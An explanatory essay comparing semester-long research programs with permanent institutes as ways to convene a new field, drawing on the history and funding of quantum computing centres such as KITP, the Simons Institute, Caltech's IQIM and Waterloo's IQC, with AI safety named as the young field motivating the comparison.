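# Semester-long research programs or permanent institutes: how to convene a new research field

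## What semester programs and permanent institutes are

A semester program is a residential research program on one theme that lasts about three to five months, and its participants keep their jobs elsewhere. A permanent institute focuses on one subject, employs its own researchers and has no planned end date. Governments, universities and private donors use both to build new fields of research. A funder with limited money for a young field may have to choose between supporting many people for a few months through a semester program and supporting a few people for many years at an institute.

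Quantum computing had both a semester program and a permanent institute within about six years of the discovery that made it famous, which makes it a good field for comparing the two. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems such as single ions whose joint states are too complicated for an ordinary computer to record efficiently. This lets it solve some problems with far less work. The discovery was an algorithm, published by the mathematician Peter Shor in 1994, that finds the prime factors of an N-digit number in time that grows as N³. The ordinary methods then known took time that grew faster than any power of N. Qubits are also very prone to error, and much of the field's research is on how to compute reliably despite this.

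In 1996 physicists still disagreed about whether quantum computers were possible. The Caltech physicist John Preskill spoke at a conference in Santa Barbara that December and turned his remarks into a paper, *Quantum Computing*. In it he asked whether anyone should want to build a quantum computer and whether anyone could, and admitted that he did not know. Two other speakers, Serge Haroche and Rolf Landauer, thought the optimists were far too hopeful. Nearly thirty years later, Preskill told Caltech that quantum computers are already valuable for scientific exploration, though wider effects on society might take twenty years or longer.

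AI safety is research to reduce the risks from powerful AI. Researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to notice and contain the damage when they do not. MATS, a nonprofit that trains people for this work, describes it as one of the most "talent-constrained" challenges in the world. The field is especially short of senior researchers, meaning people who can independently choose research problems, lead projects and supervise others.

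### Four forms

A funder can also pay for a program host or a research network, which are less familiar. A program host is a permanent organisation that has few or no permanent researchers and mainly runs a changing series of semester programs. A research network is a lasting group of researchers who stay at their own institutions and receive money to meet regularly.

| | Who employs the researchers? | How long do they stay? | Who picks the subject? | What remains afterwards? |
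|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semester program | Their home institutions | Three to five months | The organisers who propose it and the host that accepts it | Papers, recorded talks, new acquaintances |
| Standing institute | The institute, or the university around it | Years, sometimes a career | The founders, once | Staff, students, often laboratories |
| Program host | Home institutions, apart from a handful of permanent staff | Visitors for a semester, staff for years | A committee, afresh for each program | A building and a staff ready for the next theme |
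| Research network | Their home institutions | Years of membership, with short meetings | The founders, then the members | The group, while the money lasts |

A professor who joins a semester program usually returns to the same post when it ends, and the host helps with the costs of the stay. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara hosts physics programs. KITP's *Quantum Information*, the call for a 2001 program on quantum computing and related subjects, offered visitors an office, computing facilities, housing and money towards travel and living expenses. Visitors could try the new subject for a few months without resigning from their jobs. Younger researchers are a partial exception, because some hosts give them fellowships. Winter (2025) invited applications to the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley either for research fellowships or for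 long-term visits, which were open only to active researchers past their postdoctoral years.

Jobs at a permanent institute are tied to its subject, but the employer is often a university. Caltech's Institute for Quantum Information and Matter (IQIM) draws its professors from five of the university's departments, including physics and computer science. Its counterpart at the University of Waterloo in Canada is closer to being a separate department. The Institute for Quantum Computing's *About IQC* lists laboratories, a facility for making quantum devices, and master's and doctoral programs in quantum information. The difference would matter if funding ended, because professors with university posts would presumably keep them and could either continue working on the subject or move to others.

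The founders of a permanent institute choose its subject at the start, while a program host chooses subjects for each semester, mostly from outside proposals. SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, invites researchers to propose themes, and its scientific committee chooses among them. Planning starts about three years ahead, and a subject can have only one program in ten years, except in extraordinary cases. IPAM's *Long Programs* describes a similar system at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles, where an advisory board reviews most proposals each November.

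The results of a semester program are harder to point to than a building. Some are published. Zalka's *Threshold Estimate for Fault Tolerant Quantum Computation*, on how small a quantum computer's error rate must be for long calculations to work, came partly out of Santa Barbara's 1996 program and partly out of a stay at Los Alamos. The rest are the knowledge and contacts that participants take away, which are easy to overlook or exaggerate.

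### The host stays and the theme changes

The Simons Institute hosts semester programs whose themes and residents change, but the institute itself is permanent, like Caltech's.

The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science and mathematics, created the Simons Institute at Berkeley in 2012 with $60 million for ten years. SIAM News' *Berkeley Tops Competition for Simons Institute in Theoretical CS* (2012) described a plan for two programs each semester, with about sixty scientists on campus at any one time. Four of the sixty were to be permanent: the director (Richard Karp), an associate director, and two senior scientists with broad enough knowledge to mentor visitors as the subject changed. More than a thousand visiting scientists took part in the first five years, according to Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology*. The Daily Californian's *A game changer* (2023) later reported that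 each program had about 80 people.

The themes have little in common except that each can use the theory of computing. The institute began full operation in autumn 2013 with the foundations of big data analysis and real analysis in computer science (Begany, *The Future of Computing*, 2013). In spring 2014 the themes were evolutionary biology and quantum Hamiltonian complexity, which combines quantum physics and computer science, and Simons Foundation's *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing Opens in Berkeley* (2014) reported more than 100 long-term visitors. For autumn 2026 the institute scheduled spectral theory and pseudorandomness, both topics in pure theory.

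KITP, in Santa Barbara, had run temporary programs on different topics for years before it held one on quantum computers. Its *Past Programs* page lists planet formation in 1992 and string theory in 1993. It also shows that the quantum program, in the second half of 1996, overlapped almost exactly with one on new ideas for particle accelerators, and that a program on supernovae was under way by August 1997. KITP could hold the quantum program without becoming a quantum institute, and it had nothing to close down when the program ended.

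A permanent institute does not necessarily have longer-term funding than a host of temporary programs. The Simons Institute, which hosts temporary programs, has received its core funding in ten-year blocks. Its renewal grant from the Simons Foundation provides $35.5 million from 2022 to June 2032, according to Computational Complexity's *Simons Institute Gets Another Decade* (2020). Caltech's permanent institute has had to win renewals at shorter intervals. It opened on a five-year, $5 million award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), according to a grant abstract on Grantome, and a later NSF award provided $13.8 million for six more years, as Caltech announced. The permanent institute's long-term commitment is to its subject and its people.

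A funder chooses between paying for a program at an existing host, creating a new host, and founding an institute for one subject. A research network could accompany any of these, or replace them where nobody is willing to relocate.

A funder can sponsor a program at an existing host, which gives a young field the use of an established building, staff and reputation. Where a scientific committee chooses the themes, though, money alone may not secure a place on the calendar. The funder also needs researchers the committee respects to propose the theme, and at SLMath at least three organisers must commit to being there for the whole program. Afterwards the host moves on to other themes. KITP held programs on quantum information in 1996, 2001 and 2009, with gaps of about five and eight years between them.

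Creating a new host avoids that wait but brings a longer one at the start. The competition for the Simons Institute was in its final rounds in 2011, when the Computational Complexity post's writer was on Chicago's losing team. Berkeley announced the award on 1 May 2012 in *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute* (Yang, 2012). The university then had to turn a former chemistry building into offices and common rooms, and the institute began full operation in autumn 2013, more than a year after the award.

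A host that runs two programs a semester also needs forty themes every ten years, not counting summers. Theoretical computer science, with its connections to physics, biology and economics, can supply that many. A single young field might not have enough, so a host devoted to one would probably have to run fewer programs or repeat themes sooner.

A permanent institute can start small. Caltech's first award was $1 million a year, compared with $6 million a year for the Simons Institute, and Preskill recalled that Caltech's institute had no space of its own at first. The award somewhat understates the institute's cost, since it excludes whatever the university spent on professors and rooms. But the founder of a permanent institute can't easily change its subject if the field turns out to be less promising than it looked.

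### Quantum computing, 1994 to 2014

The main dates are these:

- **1994.** Shor published the factoring algorithm. In 1995 he showed how to protect stored quantum information against errors, and in 1996 how to compute with components that make errors. Preskill (2026), in *Quantum error correction gets real*, presents these three results together as the way Shor changed the world.
- **July to December 1996.** KITP, then simply the Institute for Theoretical Physics, held its program "Quantum Computers and Quantum Coherence".
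- **September 2000.** Caltech opened the Institute for Quantum Information. In 2011 the institute won a larger NSF award, took in experimental work and became IQIM.
- **August to December 2001.** KITP held its second quantum program, on entanglement, decoherence (the loss of quantum behaviour through contact with the surroundings) and chaos.
- **November 2002.** Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing officially opened. Quantum Valley Investments, the firm of its donor Mike Lazaridis, places the university's agreement to set it up in 2001, but the institute itself gives 2002 as its founding year.
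- **September to December 2009.** KITP held a third program, under the title of KITP's *Quantum Information Science*.
- **2012.** The Simons Foundation established the Simons Institute, which ran its program on quantum Hamiltonian complexity in spring 2014.

The 1996 program preceded Caltech's institute by four years. The 2001 program began less than a year after the institute opened, so its organizers and participants evidently still saw a use for a semester together even with a permanent centre.

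The order of events does not show that the 1996 program led to the institutes. In his account of Caltech's institute, Preskill starts with Shor's result and then describes joint group meetings with the experimental physicist Jeff Kimble, which the two called the Quantum Computing Club. In 1999 the NSF asked them and others to organise a workshop on the promise of the field, and the institute opened the next year. The workshop also brought researchers together, but on a much smaller scale than a semester in Santa Barbara.

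## How a semester program is run, and what it did for quantum computing

Arranging a semester program takes more than a year. Researchers propose a theme, a scientific board reviews the proposal, the organisers invite people, and others apply to come. The semester usually has a few workshops with long free stretches between them. Some hosts bring the participants back for a reunion.

### From proposal to reunion

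The Simons Institute gets its themes from researchers who want to run programs on them. Kannan (2026), in *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals*, asked for proposals by 15 June 2026 for programs in autumn 2027 or later, and encouraged proposers to get informal comments from the institute's leaders first. The earliest programs would start about fourteen months after the deadline, though the institute may choose some themes two years ahead. A proposal can be for an ordinary semester, a full year, a shorter summer program or, for the first time in 2026, a short intensive program during a semester.

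The proposers normally become the organisers, so the board chooses them as well as the theme. Organisers have a lot of say over who comes. At the Simons Center for Geometry and Physics, a separate host at Stony Brook in New York, an advisory committee reviews proposals in mid-October and mid-February, according to the center's *Call for Proposals*. The organisers then send the center a list of people to invite and approve the wording of the invitation, according to its *Program Organizer Information*. The first invitations go out nine months before the program starts, or as soon as possible after approval, and the organisers themselves contact anyone who hasn't replied.

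Other researchers can apply. The Simons Institute closes applications for its fellowships and long-term visits about nine months before the semester. Winter's call lists a deadline of 15 November 2025 for autumn 2026, and the institute's *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2027* (2026) lists 1 April 2026 for spring 2027. KITP closed applications for its 2001 quantum program seven months ahead. It also let visiting scholars nominate their own graduate students and postdocs to come with them.

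| Step | Host | Time before the program starts |
|---|---|---|
| Planning begins | SLMath | About three years |
| Proposals close | Simons Institute | Fourteen months or more |
| Proposals close | Simons Center, Stony Brook | About eleven months or more |
| First invitations go out | Simons Center, Stony Brook | About nine months |
| Applications close | Simons Institute | About nine months |
| Applications close | KITP, for the 2001 program | Seven months |

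A funder with no organisers yet needs additional months to find them and write a proposal. Someone who decided in early 2026 to sponsor a Simons Institute program could therefore have hoped for one in autumn 2027, about a year and a half later.

The Simons Institute usually runs two programs at once, though Kannan (2025), in *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2026*, announced only one for that spring, and the call for spring 2027 also listed only one. Each program usually has 60 to 80 people. About sixteen programs had run by summer 2017, and the institute had a thousand or more visitors in its first five years, which averages a little over sixty per program.

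Many programs open with teaching, since participants from different disciplines may not know each other's basic methods. In autumn 2002 MSRI, as SLMath was then called, ran a semester on quantum computing in Berkeley with support from the US Office of Naval Research. It opened with a five-day introductory workshop in late August. Three workshops on more specialised topics followed in September, October and November, covering algorithms and complexity, models of quantum computing, and information and cryptography. A fifth workshop began on 13 December. The workshops took up about five of the semester's sixteen weeks.

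Workshops also bring in people who can't stay for long. QURECA, which lists events for the quantum industry, advertised one at the Simons Institute in April 2024 for researchers from universities and companies. They would discuss how to measure the errors of existing quantum computers and how to adapt error correction to them. People elsewhere could register to watch a livestream or recordings.

The rest of the semester is mostly unscheduled. KITP's list of talks for the 2001 program has seven between 19 and 29 November, three of them by Emanuel Knill of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Residents who went to every talk would still have had most of each day for their own work and for conversation.

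Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who wrote about the Simons Institute's renewal on the Computational Complexity blog, values the free time there more than the workshops. He avoided the workshops when he visited for a week, because he thinks the institute is at its best when strong researchers connected by a program talk, work and socialise together. He also joined other complexity theorists in a pub trivia team.

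Fortnow never took part in a full semester, because he became a department chair as the institute was starting. He was also an established researcher who already knew people there. A physicist who had just begun to learn computer science might have got more from the opening tutorials, and might have needed them to benefit from the conversations. Fortnow praised the institute's collection of recorded talks, which anyone can watch.

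A reunion gives participants time to finish work they began during the semester or to start something new with people they met. The Simons Institute has held "extended reunions" for a program on quantum computing and one on the theory of computer systems.

### Santa Barbara in 1996

David DiVincenzo, a physicist at IBM, became strongly interested in quantum computing in 1994, when he read two papers by the physicist David Deutsch. He recalled in *Quantum Gates and Circuits* that he and Wojciech Zurek of Los Alamos organised the December 1996 conference of KITP's first quantum program. They also seem to have invited people to the longer program, because Shor and Laflamme thanked them in *Quantum MacWilliams Identities* for an invitation to Santa Barbara in October 1996, two months before the conference.

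Shor worked at AT&T and Raymond Laflamme in the theoretical astrophysics group at Los Alamos. Both also gave Santa Barbara as an address on their paper on the limits of quantum error-correcting codes. These codes spread the information in one qubit over several, so that a computer can find and repair errors. Shor and Laflamme wanted to know which codes were impossible. They derived equations linking two lists of non-negative numbers that describe any such code. If no non-negative numbers satisfy the equations for a proposed code, that code cannot exist.

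They used this to prove that nine qubits are too few to protect one qubit against errors in any two. An extension of the method ruled out ten. Shor and three other colleagues had already constructed a code with eleven, so eleven is the minimum.

A second paper from the program, Loss and DiVincenzo's *Quantum Computation with Quantum Dots*, proposed a new kind of hardware that would use the spin of a single electron as a qubit. Each electron would sit in a quantum dot, a tiny region of semiconductor, separated from the next dot by an electrical barrier. Lowering the barrier for about 25 trillionths of a second would make two neighbouring spins swap states. Lowering it for half as long would produce an operation that, together with rotations of single spins, is enough for any quantum computation.

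Daniel Loss and DiVincenzo admitted that their gates would be far less accurate than theorists wanted and that building them would need advances in several experimental techniques. But the idea lasted, and Loss (2024), in his *Curriculum Vitae*, lists himself as co-director of a Swiss national centre on spin qubits that runs from 2020 to 2032.

Loss and DiVincenzo both gave Santa Barbara as their first address, and they thanked the NSF for a grant that is identified as KITP's in another paper, *On the von Neumann capacity of noisy quantum channels*. That paper is about how much quantum information can get through an unreliable connection. Most of the work on it took place at the program, according to its acknowledgments, which also mention discussions there with Howard Barnum and Michael Nielsen. The same grant supported *Error correction and symmetrization in quantum computers*, whose author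 thanked DiVincenzo, Shor and Andrew Steane for clarifying remarks.

These acknowledgments are good evidence that people worked on important problems at the program, but weaker evidence that the program caused the work. Zurek, Shor and Laflamme had published together, with Isaac Chuang, in 1995, so they already knew each other when Zurek invited the other two. The program gave them time together, but they might well have written the paper without it.

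The conference ran from 15 to 18 December, and the Royal Society published its papers in 1998 in *Proceedings of the ITP Conference on Quantum Coherence and Decoherence*. A large fraction of the papers were about quantum computing and apparently not about coherence. In the preface, DiVincenzo (1998) wrote that he and Zurek had not intended any false advertising, since he saw a quantum computer as a very ambitious way of exploiting coherence.

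The meeting also brought together optimists and sceptics. Serge Haroche argued that an error in one qubit can ruin a state shared by many. He pointed out that error correction needs extra qubits and operations, which bring more chances of error. He also doubted that the error rate could ever be low enough, because the strong interactions that make qubits compute also tend to expose them to their surroundings. Preskill replied that, according to recent theory, correction works for computations of any length if the error rate of each operation is below a critical value. He suggested one error per million operations as a reasonable target, which was about the limit other physicists had estimated for trapped-ion computers.

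The participants also disagreed about the purpose of quantum computers. Preskill thought simulating physical systems would matter more than factoring numbers. Some people at the conference dismissed this as the bias of a physicist who cared only about his own problems.

### The return to Santa Barbara

DiVincenzo, Zurek, Carlton Caves, Ataç Imamoglu and Mark Srednicki coordinated KITP's second quantum program, which ran from 13 August to 20 December 2001. They wanted to connect quantum computing with quantum chaos, which studies quantum systems whose classical counterparts behave unpredictably. Their reasons were partly practical, since interactions between qubits might make a quantum computer chaotic, and the usual theory treated a qubit's surroundings as simpler than they are. The coordinators also linked the program with a nanoscience program KITP was running at the same time.

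People from both sides gave talks. Knill lectured on computing with light, and DiVincenzo on computing by teleportation, a way of transferring quantum states. Fritz Haake of the University of Essen spoke about how large quantum systems lose their quantum behaviour.

A conference in early December presented recent work to a wider group, as one had in 1996. KITP's *ITP Conference on Quantum Information* (2001) lists Preskill on the first morning, speaking about a form of quantum memory, and Richard Cleve, then at the University of Calgary, on algorithms and cryptography. KITP also set aside two poster sessions for other participants.

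The talks show what people were working on in Santa Barbara, but it is hard to tell what they would have done elsewhere. A program in 1996 could also do more for the field than one in 2001, when Caltech already had an institute and many of the basic results had been published.

DiVincenzo returned as a coordinator of the 2009 program, with Loss, Debbie Leung and Wim van Dam. They planned to bring together computer scientists, mathematicians, and theoretical and experimental physicists. In its program description, KITP justified meeting again by saying that researchers had developed many powerful techniques that most of the field had not yet learned to use.

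### Berkeley in 2014, 2020 and 2024

The Simons Institute's 2014 program on quantum Hamiltonian complexity covered a subject that physicists and computer scientists had approached from different directions. A Hamiltonian is a mathematical description of a system's energy. Physicists want to know a material's lowest-energy states because these determine how it behaves when very cold. For computer scientists, finding the lowest energy is a quantum version of a familiar type of problem, finding values that satisfy as many rules as possible.

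A big open question in the subject is the quantum PCP conjecture, which holds, roughly, that even estimating the lowest energy to within a fixed fraction of the total is as hard as computing it precisely. The mathematician Michael Freedman and the physicist Matthew Hastings proposed a simpler statement that must be true if the conjecture is. Their paper appeared in a journal in January 2014, around the time the Berkeley program began, and a survey of the whole subject came out later that year.

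The institute returned to quantum computing in spring 2020 with the program "The Quantum Wave in Computing", which the pandemic interrupted. In spring 2024 it held another, on quantum algorithms, complexity and fault tolerance. The organisers were Anurag Anshu, Nikolas Breuckmann, Patrick Hayden, Sandy Irani, Urmila Mahadev and Umesh Vazirani. The other program that semester was on error-correcting codes, which are essential for reliable quantum computers, so the two groups had good reason to talk.

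### Tracing one proof

Two of the 2024 organisers had helped prove Freedman and Hastings's no low-energy trivial states (NLTS) conjecture. Anshu, Breuckmann and Nirkhe completed the proof (*NLTS Hamiltonians from good quantum codes*, 2022) partly at a Simons Institute reunion, so it is a useful case for judging how much credit a program deserves.

The conjecture is about how complicated low-energy states must be. A quantum circuit prepares a state in a series of steps, and the number of steps is its depth. For most familiar systems, a shallow circuit can prepare some state of fairly low energy. Freedman and Hastings conjectured that in some systems every state below a certain energy needs a circuit whose depth grows with the number of qubits. If no such systems existed, a description of a shallow circuit would always give a short proof that a low-energy state exists, which an ordinary computer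 could check. The quantum PCP conjecture would then almost certainly be false.

Anshu, Breuckmann and Chinmay Nirkhe built their systems from quantum error-correcting codes. A code has a list of checks, and in these systems each violated check adds energy, so a low-energy state violates only a few. Measuring such a state gives a string of zeros and ones that almost satisfies the checks. They showed that these strings fall into clusters that are far apart.

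The qubits can be measured in two standard ways, and a version of the uncertainty principle prevents the results from being concentrated in a single cluster for both. In at least one case, the results must therefore be spread over distant clusters, and a shallow circuit cannot produce such a spread. The necessary circuit depth grows at least logarithmically with the number of qubits.

*NLTS Hamiltonians and Strongly-Explicit SoS Lower Bounds from Low-Rate Quantum LDPC Codes* (2023) calls the result perhaps the most significant progress towards the quantum PCP conjecture and extends it to a wider class of codes.

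The team wrote in the acknowledgments that they completed the work while Anshu and Nirkhe were taking part in the extended reunion of "The Quantum Wave in Computing". They didn't credit the reunion or the original program with the idea. They also didn't mention Breuckmann, who was at University College London, as a participant. Nirkhe was already at Berkeley and would have been nearby without the reunion.

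The three had also worked in pairs. Anshu and Nirkhe had published an earlier paper on the same kind of problem, and Anshu and Breuckmann had just proved a weaker version of the conjecture in *A construction of Combinatorial NLTS* (2022), where they thanked Nirkhe for discussions. The codes in the final proof came from Anthony Leverrier and Gilles Zémor. The reunion put two of the three in the same place while they finished, which may have helped, but most of what the proof needed already existed.

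Successful research can also lead to a program. Zémor later helped organise the 2024 program on error-correcting codes. By then the proof and the codes behind it were well known, so it made sense for the institute to build a semester around both subjects.

### What a program costs

The Simons Foundation's first grant was $6 million a year. The institute ran two programs each semester, or four a year, so each could have used at most $1.5 million of the grant. The actual amount must have been lower, because the institute also had to pay for permanent staff and summer programs. Even $1.5 million, split among 60 to 80 participants, is about $19,000 to $25,000 each. That would help with travel and rent for a few months, but it is much less than a professor's salary for a semester.

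The renewal grant is smaller, at about $3.6 million a year, or $890,000 for each of four programs. If the institute continues to run only one program in spring, it will run three a year, with about $1.2 million for each.

The Daily Californian reported that in 2023 the institute received a further $40 million from Simons Foundation International, a related funder, which also promised to match up to $25 million from other donors. If other donors gave the full $25 million, the total, including the match, would be $90 million. The cost per program depends on how many years the money has to last, so this funding is hard to compare with the earlier grants.

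None of these figures includes the salaries that universities and companies keep paying while their employees are away. Suppose thirty participants are professors who each cost their universities $200,000 a year in salary and benefits. Four months of their time would cost $2 million, more than the program's largest possible share of the original grant. The universities would mostly have paid these salaries anyway, so a semester program is cheap for its funder, but the professors give up teaching or other research to attend.

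The papers that came out of the programs show that other funders share the expense. An NSF award at Harvard supported Anshu, a different NSF grant supported Nirkhe, and a British research council funded Breuckmann. NSF grants to KITP and to a Caltech laboratory supported the 1996 paper on noisy channels.

This arrangement depends on someone else paying the participants. A researcher without a job needs a fellowship, which costs the host more than travel and housing.

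### How programs fail

A program can have many participants and still have few people around on an ordinary day. If eighty people each stay for one month of a four-month program, only about twenty are there at a time, and they keep changing. Workshops make this worse if most visitors stay only from Monday to Friday. KITP's help with expenses in 2001 went to long-term participants, which gave people a reason to stay. SLMath requires at least three organisers to be there throughout, for a similar purpose.

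Organisers can also invite too many of their friends. The organisers of KITP's quantum programs overlapped a good deal. DiVincenzo helped to organise activities in 1996, 2001 and 2009, Zurek did so in 1996 and 2001, and Loss, a visitor in 1996, was a coordinator in 2009. Some of this is unavoidable in a small field, and experienced organisers know who is doing good work. But a program full of existing collaborators does little to bring in new people. Open applications help if the organisers haven't already filled most of the places by invitation.

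Some good researchers can't come because they have small children or an elderly parent to care for. The Simons Institute's senior development director hoped the 2023 gift would help more of them attend. For a funder who wants particular people in a new field, childcare and family housing may be more useful than another workshop.

Even a successful semester may lead nowhere if the participants go home to other work. The gaps between KITP's quantum programs, five and eight years, were too long for the institute to keep a group together by itself. Participants can address this by holding a reunion or moving closer to the institute. A researcher who had set up a group in Santa Barbara told the *Newsletter from the KITP* that the institute's programs would "bring everyone I would ever want to talk to right to me" (Savani, 2006). The group would stay while the visitors changed, giving it some of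 the advantages of both a permanent institute and a semester program.

In 2020 the pandemic forced the Simons Institute to move its activities online. Workshops still worked fairly well, and Fortnow noted that more people could attend them. But Preskill told the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2021) that online meetings were a poor substitute for the lunches and dinners where people try out questions and come up with ideas. His group managed reasonably well because its members already knew each other, but new students found it hard to become part of the community. Like those students, many people in a new field's program would not yet know the others.

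## How a permanent institute is run, and what it did for quantum computing

A permanent institute can open within a year or two of the decision to found it but may take more than a decade to reach full size. The founder has to find a director, decide whether the institute will belong to a university, create jobs for researchers and places for students, and then keep raising money.

### Setting one up

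Mike Lazaridis, who made his fortune from the BlackBerry, began by securing a director. In 2001 he persuaded the University of Waterloo to set up the Institute for Quantum Computing and to recruit Raymond Laflamme from Los Alamos to run it, according to Quantum Valley Investments' *Timeline*. Laflamme had been one of the visitors in Santa Barbara five years earlier.

A good scientist may not want to spend much of their time on budgets, and Waterloo later divided the job. David Fransen, a government official, took over administration, fundraising and government relations while Laflamme continued to lead the science, as Research Money's *Fransen leaving Industry Canada to head Waterloo’s Institute for Quantum Computing* reported.

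An institute inside a university can use the university's payroll, accountants and right to award degrees, but it gives up some control over its staff. Waterloo's quantum researchers hold their professorships in ordinary departments, which assess them every year with advice from the institute's director. Industry Canada (2013), the government department that evaluated the institute after giving it a large grant, noted that the university's rules also govern their promotion and tenure. Membership of the institute lasts five years at a time.

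Lazaridis also paid for an institute that belongs to no university. He launched the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo in 2000 with a pledge of $100 million, about a third of his wealth at the time. (Sums for Waterloo are in Canadian dollars.) ISED's *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021), a review by Canada's innovation department, found that its researchers do very little teaching or administration. The institute still relies on universities for some of its staff, and in 2019–20 it had three professors recruited jointly with the Institute for Quantum Computing.

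Professorships are usually the slowest jobs to create, because the institute and a university department have to agree on whom to hire. Grant-funded research posts are quicker. Postdoc positions are quicker still, since they last only a few years and carry no promise of a permanent job. Doctoral students need a university to award their degrees, and at Waterloo they complete the requirements of an ordinary faculty as well as those of the quantum program.

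### A small theory group at Caltech

Before they had an institute, John Preskill and Jeff Kimble had a quantum computing grant from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Preskill used some of it to bring over Alexei Kitaev, a young Russian physicist who had been unable to get a copy of Shor's factoring paper and had worked out a more general method himself. The grant was supposed to last five years, but a new program manager at DARPA cut it after two, as Preskill recalled in Zierler's interview *John Preskill* (2021).

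They next asked the NSF for a large centre with both theorists and experimenters. The NSF's program manager wanted only the theorists. The institute opened in September 2000, about a year after the NSF's workshop on the field, with $1 million a year. It opened that quickly partly because Caltech didn't need to recruit senior people. The eight investigators in Caltech's announcement, including Preskill as director, were already on its faculty.

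Preskill began by hiring Kitaev. Making him a professor would have required Caltech's full hiring process, but with a committee's approval Preskill could appoint him a senior research associate. That position was for researchers of similar standing to a tenured professor. It involved no teaching, and the grant paid the salary. Kitaev later became a professor at Caltech.

Preskill could also get almost any postdoc he wanted, because few other places were competing for them. He gave the postdocs a lot of freedom and deliberately put computer scientists in the same offices as physicists. Almost forty visitors came in roughly the first year, for a few days to several months (Preskill, 2001, *Caltech Establishes IQI*). Dave Bacon, a former postdoc, remembered that everybody in quantum computing seemed to come and give a talk just outside his office (Shamout, *Quantum's Hub*).

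By 2014, 34 former postdocs had taken faculty jobs or joined the staff of national laboratories, according to Grantome. Many of them would probably have done well anywhere, because Preskill could choose from the best young people in the field. But few other institutes offered new PhDs full-time work on quantum information, so some might otherwise have gone into another subject.

The NSF renewed its support for three years in 2005 and for six years in 2008. The 2008 award was $3.8 million, or about $640,000 a year. Over those six years the institute had 25 postdocs, and the NSF helped support eleven graduate students, seven of whom had received their doctorates by the end. The full cost was higher, because from 2011 Caltech pooled the award with other money.

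It took eleven years, until 2011, to add the experimenters, who were the other half of the original plan. In October 2010 the Moore Foundation, a private funder of science, had awarded $5 million over 64 months, according to its *Institute for Quantum Information and Matter*. Preskill said this emboldened the group to enter an NSF competition that had more than fifty proposals for one or two new centres. The group won $12.6 million, as Fesenmaier announced for Caltech.

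### A large donor's institute at Waterloo

Waterloo's institute also began modestly. Lazaridis and the university agreed to create it in 2001, and it opened in the university's physics building in November 2002. It started with a $3 million gift from Lazaridis and his wife Ophelia, which two public funders matched. The couple then gave $30.3 million in 2004 and more than $17 million in 2005, and pledged another $50 million in 2007. Lazaridis also persuaded Ontario in 2006 and the Canadian government in 2009 to contribute $50 million each.

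In 2008 the institute began a $300 million expansion. It planned to spend $80 million on a building, $20 million on equipment and up to $100 million on staff and training, and to put $100 million into an endowment. At a 4 per cent payout, the endowment would provide $4 million a year. The Institute for Quantum Computing says its members and affiliates received close to $25 million in 2024–25, so even an endowment that large would cover only a small part of the work.

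Lazaridis gave $12.5 million towards the building in 2005, but construction didn't begin until 2007, and the institute didn't start moving in until September 2012. The institute has about 52,000 square feet of laboratories there, and the building is designed to limit vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference.

Hiring professors was slower. Research Money reported that the 2005 gift allowed the institute to grow to 30 professors, 50 postdocs and 150 students. Four years later it had 18 professors, and the Institute for Quantum Computing's *Director's Report* (2017) still put the number at 29. Postdocs and students were much easier to find:

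| | 2009–10 | 2013–14 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 18 | 20 | 32 |
| Postdocs | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Graduate students | 48 | 104 | 203 |

Early in this period, when the expansion was fully under way, recruiting researchers was a bigger obstacle than money. People who spoke to Industry Canada said competition for researchers was intense, and members of the institute's scientific advisory committee preferred to wait for very good candidates. Later the institute recruited about two professors a year. At that rate, a new institute would take ten years to reach twenty professors, even if nobody left.

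The number of graduate students grew faster than the number of professors, reaching about six students per professor in 2019–20, up from fewer than three a decade earlier. An institute can expand this way for a while, but students still need experienced supervisors.

Some of the money also has to go to things other than research. The institute spent about $19 million of the 2009 federal grant on people and operations. It spent 59 per cent of this on research, training and innovation, and the rest on management, communications and computing.

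### What a semester is too short for

A doctorate usually takes several years. A visitor to a semester program can suggest a problem to a student or help with a proof, but someone else has to help when the student's first idea fails. Waterloo's 203 graduate students could each have a supervisor who expected to stay until the student finished.

Equipment also takes years to develop. One Waterloo researcher developed a tool for working with superconductors without contaminating them, which he said gave his team more precision than its competitors. The institute also helps fund the university's facility for making quantum devices, which 195 researchers from 59 groups across Canada used in 2019–20. A permanent laboratory can therefore benefit many people the institute doesn't employ.

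Permanent staff can also keep working on an idea that is far from practical use. When Kitaev visited Caltech in 1997, he told Preskill about a way to compute with anyons, exotic particles that can exist in two-dimensional materials. Moving certain anyons around one another changes the state of the whole group. No single anyon holds the information, so a disturbance in one place can't easily damage it, and a computer built this way would resist errors.

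The institute hired Kitaev three years later. Its report on the years 2008 to 2014 describes a way to produce anyons in networks of superconducting wires, but still describes computers that use them as a future possibility. No semester program could have supported the work for that long. An ordinary professorship could have, so the institute's particular contribution was to quickly create a job for someone Preskill thought others underrated. Visits were also valuable, since Preskill heard about the idea during one.

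Waterloo's work on sending quantum signals by satellite has a similar history. The project was in testing in 2013, with a Canadian space hardware manufacturer as a partner, and by 2017 the researchers had demonstrated a prototype.

Permanent institutes can host visitors too. Waterloo's institute averaged 139 visitors a year between 2013 and 2020, and the Perimeter Institute gets about a thousand a year. At Caltech a typical visit lasted a week or more, long enough for a talk and some conversations but much shorter than a semester. A permanent institute therefore offers part of what a semester program does, but its visitors mostly meet its staff rather than sixty other people who came to work on the same theme.

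### Mixed forms

In 2020 the NSF funded the Quantum Leap Challenge Institute for Present and Future Quantum Computation at Berkeley, which combined several ways of convening a field. Grantome lists the award as running from September 2020 to August 2025. The institute's members were spread over several University of California campuses, as in a research network. Like a permanent institute, it had laboratories and planned a master's program. It also arranged to work through two program hosts, the Simons Institute and IPAM, to interest more computer scientists and mathematicians in quantum computing.

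The cost is uncertain. Nextgov's *White House, NSF Invest $75 Million to Launch Three Quantum Innovation Institutes* (2020) reported a total of $75 million, or $25 million each if the three institutes shared it equally. The award record for Berkeley shows only $7.7 million, possibly because the NSF pays large awards in instalments. Either way, the institute cost much less than Waterloo's because it could use professors and laboratories that the universities already had.

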